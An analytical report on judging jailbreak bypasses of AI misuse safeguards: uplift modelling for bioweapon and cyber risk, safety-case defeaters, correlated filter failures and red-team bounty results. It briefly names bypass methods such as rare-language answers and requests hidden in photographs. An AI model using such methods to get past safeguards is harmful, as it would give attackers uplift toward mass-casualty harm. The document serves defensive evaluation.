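A bypass does not increase uplift if it gives the user only information that a search engine would have found just as quickly. A test that only counts forbidden answers would still record this bypass as a safeguard failure.

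If a bypass frees a tenth of the requests, the attacker works at normal speed on that tenth and at a third of the speed on the rest. The whole job then takes 2.8 times as long as without safeguards, instead of three times. A bypass would have to free about a fifth of the requests to push uplift past the threshold. These figures assume that every request is equally hard to get answered. If the freed tenth had accounted for half of the evasion time, uplift would be 0.081. The developer therefore needs to know which requests a bypass frees as well as how many.

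The universal bypass raises uplift sixfold, to more than four times the threshold. This is the worst case, because it assumes that attackers get the bypass without effort. If every attempt lasted exactly 2.7 months and each attacker had to spend the first month finding the bypass, uplift would be 0.116. Posting the same bypass on a public forum would then nearly double the harm.

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal bypass. Their simulated attacker screens candidate bypasses cheaply and pays for a full test only on the promising ones. For some combinations of model and field, none of the candidates was universal, and they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal bypass, if one exists. That is less than half of the $30,000 that a novice might have in the example safety case. A developer would have to convert the dollars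 into time to use such a figure in equation 4.

### How much repair time matters

The uplift of 0.216 applies if the universal bypass works all year. Suppose the developer fixes it after two weeks, and attackers keep whatever progress they made in that time. If progress is linear, the year's total is 0.036 + 0.18 × 2/52, or about 0.043, which is still under the threshold. If the fix takes a month, the total is about 0.051, which is over it. The total reaches the threshold at about 28 days. Whether a company can tolerate this bypass therefore depends on how fast it responds.

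Those 28 days start when the bypass becomes available, but the grace period in the safety case starts when the developer notices the danger. If attackers share a bypass privately for three weeks before the developer hears of it, only one week remains. Some failures go unnoticed for much longer. The gap that The Next Web reported in Anthropic's biological classifiers lasted eleven months. It affected only contractors' traffic, but in the worked example, a universal bypass open to every attacker for that long would bring the year's uplift to about 0.2.

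Repeated failures also add up. Anthropic's 2025 forecast allowed for publicly known universal bypasses on one day in ten, or even one day in five. In the example, these rates would bring uplift to 0.054 and 0.072 respectively. Anthropic's real figures may leave a much wider safety margin than the example's invented ones, but such a forecast is hard to judge until someone estimates how much harm a day of exposure does.

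In the "what if" simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal bypass takes three months to push risk over the threshold, so a one-month grace period leaves a margin of two months. The simulation assigns random start dates to attempts and introduces the bypass on a chosen day. Attackers who are halfway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone using the unsafeguarded assistant. The simulation counts each success on the day the attempt ends, and averages many runs to get a yearly rate of harm for each day.

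Before the bypass, this rate is steady and below the threshold. It then climbs and levels off at a higher value. The climb is gradual because an attempt that ends a week after the bypass appears has had only a week of extra help. The time it takes to reach the threshold depends on the settings. In the worked example, the yearly rate of uplift starts close to the threshold, so it passes 0.05 after about a week if successes count only when an attempt ends and attempt lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few long ones). A two-week repair would still keep the total for the year under 0.05, so the developer also has to decide whether its threshold limits the total or the rate.

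The simulation adds three assumptions. It treats an assistant with failed safeguards as the unsafeguarded one, which is pessimistic if bypasses make the answers worse, as one may have done in Anthropic's small trial. It also assumes that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on his current chance of success and which assistant he uses. Finally, it assumes that news of the bypass doesn't change how many people try or when they start. That is optimistic, since someone waiting for an opportunity would presumably start when he hears of one.

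### Attacks that take days

A one-month grace period suits only slow attacks. If a novice needs three months to grow and test a pathogen, the developer can close the bypass while the novice is still at an early stage, but an attacker can complete a two-day attack many times in the same month.

Some cyberattacks could be that quick. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 completed every step. Two models released in April 2026 did, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. The simulation doesn't measure success against real companies, but it suggests a problem for the uplift model, which is about how many months a person will put in before giving up. That matters much less if the AI system does the work.

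Anterola and colleagues use a different calculation for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the same product calculated without AI, and add up the differences across attack types. If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, they multiply the chances of success at each stage. With five stages at 50% each, about 3% of attacks succeed. If every stage rises to 60%, about 8% succeed. If a bypass raises only one stage to 60%, less than 4% succeed.

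They also include a factor for access, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through its public interface. With their central figures, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of that level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. A bypass that restored a few percent of public access would push the added harm above that limit. But they describe their inputs as their own illustrative estimates. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

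If the developer cannot respond fast enough, it can try to make successful attacks rarer or less damaging. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, this would lower D or the success curves without changing the evasion cost. Such work has to happen before the bypass appears, and the developer usually doesn't own the infrastructure.

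### Which way the assumptions err

The uplift model makes six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. As they stand, most could easily lead the model to understate it.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. This errs low, because it leaves out anyone who succeeds sooner.
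2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. This errs low if a helpful assistant or a well-known bypass persuades more people to try. In the worked example, ten extra attempts a year would raise uplift to 0.126 with every safeguard intact.
3. Attempts are independent. If they aren't, this alone does not change the expected number of successes, only how they cluster. But attackers who share methods also become more likely to succeed, in which case the estimate is too low. It could be too high if one attack puts the police on alert for the next.
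4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This errs low if it also helps attackers cause more damage or avoid arrest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, seven of which showed uplift. The extra risk came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, with no single factor dominating.
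5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and simply take longer. This errs low for an attacker who skips the best-guarded requests and finds those answers elsewhere.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more. This errs low if a bypass lets someone automate the work and use hundreds of answers.

The fifth assumption can produce absurd results. If the safeguards in the worked example slowed attackers tenfold, the estimated uplift would be −0.027, which would mean that releasing the assistant made the public safer. This happens because the modeled attacker keeps using the assistant even when a search engine would be quicker. A developer could prevent this by never letting p_post fall below p_none.

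The number of requests a day, Q, is harder to choose. Clymer and colleagues recommend a figure at the top of the plausible range, which is cautious when the figure is used to decide how often to patch the safeguards during testing. In equation 4, however, a higher Q lowers the estimated risk. With the same success curve, it means that an attacker needs more answers to make the same progress, and so spends more time evading the safeguards. A cautious developer might therefore need a lower figure for the equation than for the test.

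### Guesses and measurements

In the worked example, 14 attempts a year instead of ten would put uplift just over 0.05 before anyone found a bypass. Probably no one knows the real number to within 40%. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. His figures for how many people have each level of training, and what share of them would try, imply two or three attempts a year. He assumes that a much more helpful AI would roughly double the share of people without a biology doctorate who try, which contradicts the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

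The few cases observed so far may not help in estimating the change in risk. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Andrew Weber, an outside reviewer quoted in the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, considers the findings examples of state-sponsored weapons work. If he is right, these cases fall outside the uplift model, which counts only novices.

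The damage from a success is even less certain. Righetti estimates that an epidemic that takes off would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. He estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without AI coaching. Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support a numerical estimate.

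Researchers have made more progress in measuring the success curves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory for up to eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

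This result surprised the kind of people who would supply the other inputs. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. An expert who overestimates the unsafeguarded assistant errs on the cautious side, but the respondents also overestimated how well people would do without AI, which makes uplift look smaller.

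The trial may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis of the participants' conversations that found the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The earlier models' errors weaken the explanation that novices failed only because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb.

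Computer-based tasks give a much higher figure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, with a range of 2.6 to 6.9. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with programming experience did the longer coding tasks. An attacker also has to do laboratory work, so the 4.2 figure is probably too high for a whole attempt.

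The ratio between the two success curves matters a great deal. In the worked example, the unsafeguarded assistant makes attackers five times as likely to succeed. The table keeps the other invented figures and changes only this one:

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Uplift after a universal, free bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, lower end | 0.74 | −0.014 |
| Hong and colleagues, central estimate | 1.42 | 0.023 |
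| Hong and colleagues, upper end | 2.62 | 0.087 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 4.16 | 0.171 |
| The invented figure | 5 | 0.216 |

If the safeguards failed completely, uplift would stay below the developer's threshold at the trial's central estimate but reach nearly twice the threshold at the upper end. The developer could find experts to defend judging the bypass by either estimate.

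Laboratory skill is also only part of the risk. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak only about doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7% a year, whereas Equations 2 and 3 would multiply the number of successes by five. The forecasters were considering a wider category of outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, which would happen with or without the assistant.

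There is less evidence about how much safeguards reduce harm in practice. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a major epidemic if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline, if AI companies protected their models against bypasses and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The experts forecast the effect of both measures together, so a developer can't tell how much of the reduction would disappear if a bypass defeated the model's protections.

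Uncertain inputs can be entered as ranges instead of single numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to ask experts for a range for each input and then draw random values from these ranges thousands of times, which produces a spread of possible risks. A developer could use this method to report how likely uplift is to exceed the threshold before and after a bypass. With ranges as wide as Righetti's, many bypasses would change that probability only slightly.

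Comparing bypasses with each other is easier than comparing them with the threshold. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every term in the equations, so they cancel when a developer divides one bypass's uplift by another's. In the worked example, the universal bypass leads to about five times as much uplift as the one that unblocks a tenth of the requests, whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. The ratio still depends on the success curves and the evasion cost, and it holds only if neither bypass attracts new attackers. But a developer that can't estimate how many people will attempt an attack could still use the ratio to decide which bypass to fix first.

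## Which parts of the argument does a bypass break?

A developer can also judge a bypass by working out which claims in its safety case the bypass contradicts. It needs only the safety case and a good description of the bypass. The contradicted claims determine the bypass's argument severity and help the developer decide what to do next. For example, the developer should run new tests if a claim about the red team was false, or repair the safeguards faster if it broke a promise to repair them.

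### Three kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock described two ways to attack an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. Henry Prakken later drew attention to undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself.

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applies all three to safety arguments. One of its examples is the argument that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false (rebutting). If both his parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, his birth there doesn't make him British, although he may have become British later (undercutting). If he was born in London, the evidence is wrong,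 but he could still be British (undermining).

A bypass can do any of these things to an argument about safeguards. Suppose a developer claims that novices need at least 40 hours to get past its safeguards. It offers as evidence a report that the red team needed 50 hours, and reasons that novices won't be much faster than professionals.

- Rebutting: several novices get past the safeguards in three hours. The claim is false.
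- Undermining: someone publishes a bypass that makes the model answer in a rare language. The developer finds the same trick in its test logs from the first afternoon, when the grader failed to understand the answers and scored them as useless. The figure of 50 hours is wrong, and nobody knows the right one.
- Undercutting: after 60 hours of work, someone gets past the safeguards by hiding requests in photographs. This doesn't contradict the claim, and the report is accurate. But the red team only typed text, so its 50 hours say nothing about how long an attack with photographs usually takes.

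The boundaries between the kinds of defeater are not sharp. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein give the example of a review that found no ambiguous markings on a medical device's keypad. They count it as an undermining defeater if the reviewers looked at an old design, but it could equally be called undercutting, since the review was accurate about the old keypad. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out a stricter method of building safety cases. It has only two kinds of defeater and treats any evidence too weak for its claim as undercutting.

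The label also depends on the level of the tree. A bypass that rebuts a low claim undermines the argument for the claim above, because the low claim is one of its premises. Knowing whether a claim is false or has only lost its support is more useful to a developer, who has to change the product or weaken the claim if it is false but may only need a new test if it has lost its support.

### Matching bypasses to claims

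Goodenough and his colleagues search for defeaters systematically by looking for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each step of reasoning would fail. The table applies this method to the claim tree of Clymer and colleagues.

| What the bypass turns out to be | Claim it attacks | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
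| As costly as the red team predicted | None | Nothing new |
| Far cheaper than predicted | C2.2.1.4, that the testers outperform novices | Who found it, and how many people tried |
| Effective on a kind of request that nobody tested | C2.2.1.2, that the test requests are representative | Whether attackers need that kind of request |
| Effective on the live product but not on the tested version | C2.2.1.3, that the tested safeguards are no stronger | Which difference between the versions lets it through |
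| A cheap way to avoid account bans | C2.2.2, that the developer doesn't overestimate the delay from bans | How long a banned user now needs to return |
| Still working a month after the developer saw the danger | C2.1, that the developer will correct a dangerous release | Whether the forecast risk had reached the threshold |
| A new route to harm | C1, that only one route matters | Whether that route could push risk over the threshold |

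A bypass that takes as much effort as the red team predicted does not refute any part of the safety case, because the argument does not depend on bypasses being impossible. If the red team needed 50 hours and an outsider needs 55, the developer has, if anything, slightly more reason to trust its estimate.

A quick bypass is harder to interpret, because C2.2.1.4 is about averages. If a leading security researcher finds one in an afternoon, that is weak evidence about novices. A novice who finds one that quickly may have been lucky. Suppose the developer predicts that novices need 50 hours on average, with times exponentially distributed. About one novice in ten will then succeed within five hours. If ten novices try, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If the true average were only five hours, that chance would be almost 100%. At least one success within five hours is therefore only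 about 1.6 times as likely if the true average is five hours as it is if the prediction is right.

The evidence against the claim would be much stronger if at least five of the ten succeeded within five hours. The chance of that is about 0.13% if the average is 50 hours and 88% if it is five. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) recommend this kind of comparison in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. One measure they mention is the logarithm of P(E|C)/P(E|¬C), where E is the evidence and C the claim. A value near zero means the evidence is weak, and a strongly negative value means it counts against the claim. With natural logarithms, the single success scores −0.5 and the five successes −6.5. In practice, a developer seldom knows how many people tried, because people publish their successes and rarely mention their failures.

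An unrepaired bypass breaks the promise in C2.1 only if it is dangerous enough to bring risk close to the threshold. A developer could leave a harmless bypass open for a year without breaking that promise.

A new route to harm weakens the argument most. C1 contains the word "only", so one new route refutes it if that route could lead to enough harm. The old test results remain valid for the old route, but for the new one the developer has no set of harmful requests to test, no success curves and no estimate of the effort needed to evade the safeguards. The developer must produce all of these before it can argue that the assistant is safe.

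One bypass can also undermine several claims. If it lets an attacker automate the work and use hundreds of answers a day, it contradicts the experts' figure of three, which supports C2.2.1.3. It also contradicts an assumption of the uplift model, which undermines C2.2.3.

### Why the wording of a claim matters

The same bypass can invalidate one developer's safety case but not another's if the two worded their claims differently. The table compares four claims about the same safeguards in two situations. In the first, a researcher finds a universal bypass and reports it privately. In the second, someone posts it where any novice can find it.

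| Claim | Private report | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| No universal bypass exists | Refuted | Refuted |
| In 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal bypass | Still true | Still true |
| A bypass costs most attackers more than they will pay | Probably still true | False until the developer repairs the safeguards |
| If a bypass becomes public, the developer will repair it before risk passes the threshold | Untested | Tested |

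Testing cannot prove the claim that no universal bypass exists, and a single counterexample would disprove it. A safety case built on this claim will probably fail soon after release. No later discovery can falsify the claim about 1,000 hours, but it supports very little by itself because it is about the past.

The claim about effort is better because it describes attackers in general, so one person who spends 50 hours on a bypass doesn't disprove it. However, once somebody posts a working method, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The claim about repair covers this situation, and the example safety case contains versions of both claims.

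Vague phrases such as "most attackers" and "more than they will pay" can make a claim too hard to refute, because nearly any evidence could fit them if the developer never gives a figure. A developer could instead claim that fewer than one novice in ten would get 30 requests answered within 100 hours. A single bypass wouldn't refute this, but a test with enough novices could. Anthropic's 2025 forecast about public bypasses is also specific enough to be refuted.

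### How the damage spreads upward

Bloomfield and his colleagues give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim with subclaims is true if all of them are true. Otherwise it is unsupported, even if a subclaim is false. For example, a child is safe if the medicine cabinet is locked, but an unlocked cabinet doesn't mean that she has been poisoned.

If a bypass shows that the deployed filter is weaker than the tested one, C2.2.1.3 is false. That leaves C2.2.1 unsupported, and in turn C2.2, C2 and C0. Claims on other branches are unaffected, so the developer still has good reason to believe C1 and C3. A credible doubt about the filter also leaves C0 unsupported until someone resolves it, even if nobody has investigated it yet.

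Under these rules, every bypass in the table of claims except the predicted one leaves C0 unsupported once the developer confirms that the bypass attacks the claim. The developer can use the rules to check whether the argument still holds, but not to rank the failures. To rank them, it could compare the work needed to restore the argument. A mismatch between versions might take a week of retesting, while a new route to harm would require adding a branch to the tree. The developer can also accept a flaw as a residual risk if it can justify calling the flaw insignificant, as it might for a bypass that works on one unimportant request.

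To refute C0, someone has to challenge it directly, for example by using the uplift model to show that the bypass pushes expected harm over the threshold. Bloomfield and his colleagues call this kind of challenge an exact defeater because it states the exact opposite of the claim.

Other safety engineers, who use a common way of drawing safety cases called the Goal Structuring Notation, take a less formal approach and rely on expert judgement to decide how doubt spreads. Bloomfield and his colleagues concede that any rule will be contested, because doubt can arguably spread downward too. For example, if a developer defined the harm in C0 too narrowly, the argument beneath it may be sound but support the wrong conclusion.

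### When defence in depth contains the damage

A bypass that defeats one filter may not damage the argument. In the example safety case, the red team attacks all the safeguards together, apart from the bans, and no claim is about a single filter. If a tester gets past the first classifier but the second stops her, she has spent the time and still has no answer. If a developer instead wrote a separate claim for each filter and required all of them to be true, the argument would fail whenever one filter failed, even if users never received a harmful answer.

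Joining the claims with "or" doesn't solve the problem. Bloomfield and his colleagues point out that if a system is safe as long as either of two parts works, "or" would let the developer argue for one part and ignore the other. The argument has to cover the cases where only one part works and also the case where both do, because the parts might interfere with each other. The developer also has to know how often both parts fail at once.

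As a hypothetical example, suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful requests. Suppose also that the filters always give the same verdict on a share *s* of all requests, perhaps because they learned from the same examples, and that their mistakes on the rest are unrelated. Two filters will then both miss 0.1*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) of the harmful requests, and three filters will all miss 0.1*s* + 0.001(1 − *s*).

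| Share of requests with the same verdict (*s*) | Missed by two filters | Missed by three filters | Chance that a request that passes the first filter also passes the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 19% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 55% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A safety-case claim that two filters stop at least 98% of harmful requests is true when *s* is 0% or 10% but false when it is 50%. Adding a third filter reduces the misses tenfold if the filters are independent, but hardly at all if *s* is 50%. The last column shows how well the second filter contains a failure of the first. It stops nine in ten of the requests the first one misses if the filters are independent, but fewer than half if *s* is 50%.

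Repeated attempts make the difference larger. Suppose the developer bans a user after 20 attempts, and each attempt uses a new wording with the same chance of success. A user facing two independent filters has an 18% chance of getting an answer before the ban. With *s* at 50%, the chance is 68%.

These calculations assume harmful requests arrive at random, but an attacker will look for the ones that every filter misses. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues show how a malicious act can get around several safety barriers that would stop an accident. In their example, a well-designed lid on a takeaway coffee cup prevents a spill when someone accidentally knocks the cup over, but not when someone has secretly damaged the lid.

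A red team that attacks the whole system measures how often the layers fail together, so the developer doesn't have to assume that they are independent. But the measurement only covers attacks the testers thought of, so it is worth trying a new bypass against each layer separately. If it defeats two layers that the developer believed were different, the developer learns something about *s* as well as the bypass.

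Pieces of evidence can depend on each other in the same way. A developer might support a claim with both a red-team test and a replay of old attacks, but if the same faulty grader scored both, both results could be wrong. Goodenough and his colleagues describe Littlewood and Wright's finding that adding a second line of argument doesn't always justify more confidence, and can justify less if it casts doubt on part of the first.

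### Finding the claims that need review

A safety case for a real product could have hundreds of claims, and the people who wrote them may have left the company. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, suggest that developers label each piece of evidence with its version and a list of its inputs and their versions. Software can then flag evidence that relies on an old version. In their example, engineers simplify the program that monitors fuel in heavy vehicles. The software marks a test of the program's design as out of date because the test used version 1.0 of the design and the current version is 1.1.

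A red-team report could similarly list the versions of the model, classifiers, test requests and grader. The software would then detect the mismatch behind C2.2.1.3 before an attacker did. But the hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours, so the software would flag the report every day, and engineers would soon ignore the warnings. The developer would need a rule for which changes are large enough to matter. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented their proposal, so they did not know how well it would work in practice.

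Their method also works by detecting changes to the system, so it would miss a newly discovered bypass, which exposes a weakness that was already there. Somebody has to read the report of the bypass and connect it to a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for this, based on a review of 46 papers. The form records who found the defeater and how, what triggered it, which version and component it affects, how severe and likely it is, and what should prompt another review. It also keeps arguments that reviewers rejected, so later reviewers don't have to repeat them.

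For the attack that hid requests in photographs, the card might list C2.2.1.2, record that the red team had tested only typed text, and require a new review whenever the product starts accepting another kind of file. The researchers who proposed the cards have tried them on two case studies of their own and leave studies with other users to future work.

If several doubts are open at once, the developer has to choose which to investigate first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, would begin with doubts about the reasoning itself, followed by those that could require the largest changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest with a score:

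(probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is not) ÷ effort to find out

Developers can weight the three quantities differently. In the paper's example, one doubt is that new kinds of cyberattack can go unnoticed for weeks, and the other is that managers under commercial pressure will ignore the plan for shutting the model down. With equal weights, the doubts score 1.38 and 0.85, so the developer would investigate the doubt about cyberattacks first. But the gains in confidence are only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, so the gains have almost no influence on the ranking. A low score may also mean only that a doubt is hard to investigate, such as whether managers would really shut down a profitable model.

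### Putting a number on confidence

Goodenough and his colleagues measure confidence by counting doubts. If a developer has thought of 13 reasons to doubt a claim and resolved 12, its confidence is 12|13, read as "twelve out of thirteen". They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, and stress that it is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true. To update it after a bypass, the developer just adds one to the second number. However, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence rises with each resolved doubt. A trivial doubt counts as much as a serious one. Goodenough and his colleagues consider the remaining doubts more informative than the total.

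Barrett and his colleagues apply ordinary probabilities to a small part of a safety case, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This part has seven components: three pieces of evidence, a supporting assumption for each, and an assumption that the three together are enough. If the components are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each component. For the conclusion to reach 95% with the same confidence *p* in every component, *p*⁷ must equal 0.95, so *p* is about 99.3%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%.

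The methods differ much more when confidence is low. If the seven components have invented probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gives a confidence of about 17%. The cautious method gives zero, because the doubts add up to 150%.

The example safety case for safeguards has 11 claims with no subclaims. If a developer were 95% sure of each, multiplying those figures would give 57%. A bypass that reduced confidence in C2.2.1.3 to 50% would lower the product to 30%. Adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% would give 45% before the bypass and zero after it. The results would be the same if the bypass had reduced confidence in C1 instead, although C1 would take far more work to restore. Neither calculation can reflect this difference, because both treat every claim as equally necessary.

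Barrett and his colleagues discuss other objections. The claims are rarely independent, because the same team may have produced all of them on the same budget. A developer that adds a claim to make its argument more thorough will lower its own score, unless it is completely certain of the new claim. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to compensate for this, but the adjustments bring back the personal judgement that the numbers were meant to control.

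To get probabilities, Barrett and his colleagues asked 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate the chance that each of eight doubts about a cyberattack safety case was justified. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar answers. But copies of one model probably share the same mistakes, so this consistency is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

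Confidence in an argument is also different from the level of risk. Barrett and his colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. A developer that is 95% confident in its safety case hasn't shown that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If the argument is wrong, the risk could be slightly above the threshold or far above it.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) combines probability with logical soundness, a deliberate search for objections and an assessment of the residual risks. The logic comes first in this approach, because a probability is meaningless for a claim with an unresolved defeater. After a bypass, a developer therefore has to resolve the doubt or justify accepting it, and can't just lower its confidence from 95% to 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the probabilities mainly to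 compare parts of an argument and decide where more work is needed. This seems the most defensible use, since it doesn't require anyone to believe the overall probability.

It isn't clear how confident the developer should be in its safeguards after it repairs a bypass. Barrett and his colleagues leave open whether confidence should return to its old level or rise above it. By the Baconian count, confidence rises from 12|12 before anyone found the bypass to 13|13 after the repair. But the developer has also learned that its list of doubts was incomplete, which is a reason to expect more surprises. If outsiders found three more bypasses the next month and the developer repaired them all, the count would rise to 16|16, but most people would trust the safeguards less.

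## What has testing shown about real safeguards?

AI companies have paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours attacking their safeguards, and governments and independent researchers have run their own tests. Most safeguards have failed when skilled people attacked them for long enough. Successful attacks have taken between ten minutes and a hundred hours, depending on the model and what the attacker wanted from it.

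### Anthropic's classifiers

A prototype of Anthropic's classifiers held up well in an early test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people to attack the prototype through the bounty platform HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that testers spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a 90% range of 3,200 to 7,400. No tester got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

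One tester did seem to have succeeded, but an error in the software around the classifier had let through some text that the classifier had correctly flagged.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public as a challenge. Four people got answers to all eight questions, and at least one of the four used a universal bypass.

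Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers several times. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three newer designs with the previous generation. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, a bypass is serious if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, and universal if it got all eight.

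| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Universal bypasses found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| The same in two stages, a cheap check and then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None |
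| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours to find. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged about one query in 2,000. It uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier in the second row. A safeguard that uses little computing power and rarely annoys customers is easier to keep running, which helps support the claim that the safeguards will stay in place.

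The production version may well be much stronger than the previous generation, as the table suggests, but 198,000 attempts were too few to prove it. If it were no better, and attempts were equally good in both tests, testers would have found 3.7 serious bypasses on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. They would have found 1.1 universal bypasses on average, and none about a third of the time.

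Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty found a universal bypass in the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it could truthfully have reported that it knew of no universal bypass.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

Safeguards have been less effective against government testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing and models released up to that October. The institute had found universal bypasses in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's risk report suggests that the institute was still finding new ones in August 2026.

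The bypassed models answered nearly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. This weakens Anthropic's 2025 argument that bypasses tend to make answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues did measure two bypasses that cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, but the gap between those scores suggests that an attacker could keep looking for a bypass that does less damage. Timm and colleagues also cite newer research in which the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

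The effort required to bypass safeguards has increased. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards with a publicly known bypass. The later system took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new bypass. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

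This comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend, and a little luck in finding an attack could have changed the ratio a great deal. It may also understate how much the safeguards improved. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies explains that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. The testers who needed seven hours were probably more skilled than they had been six months earlier.

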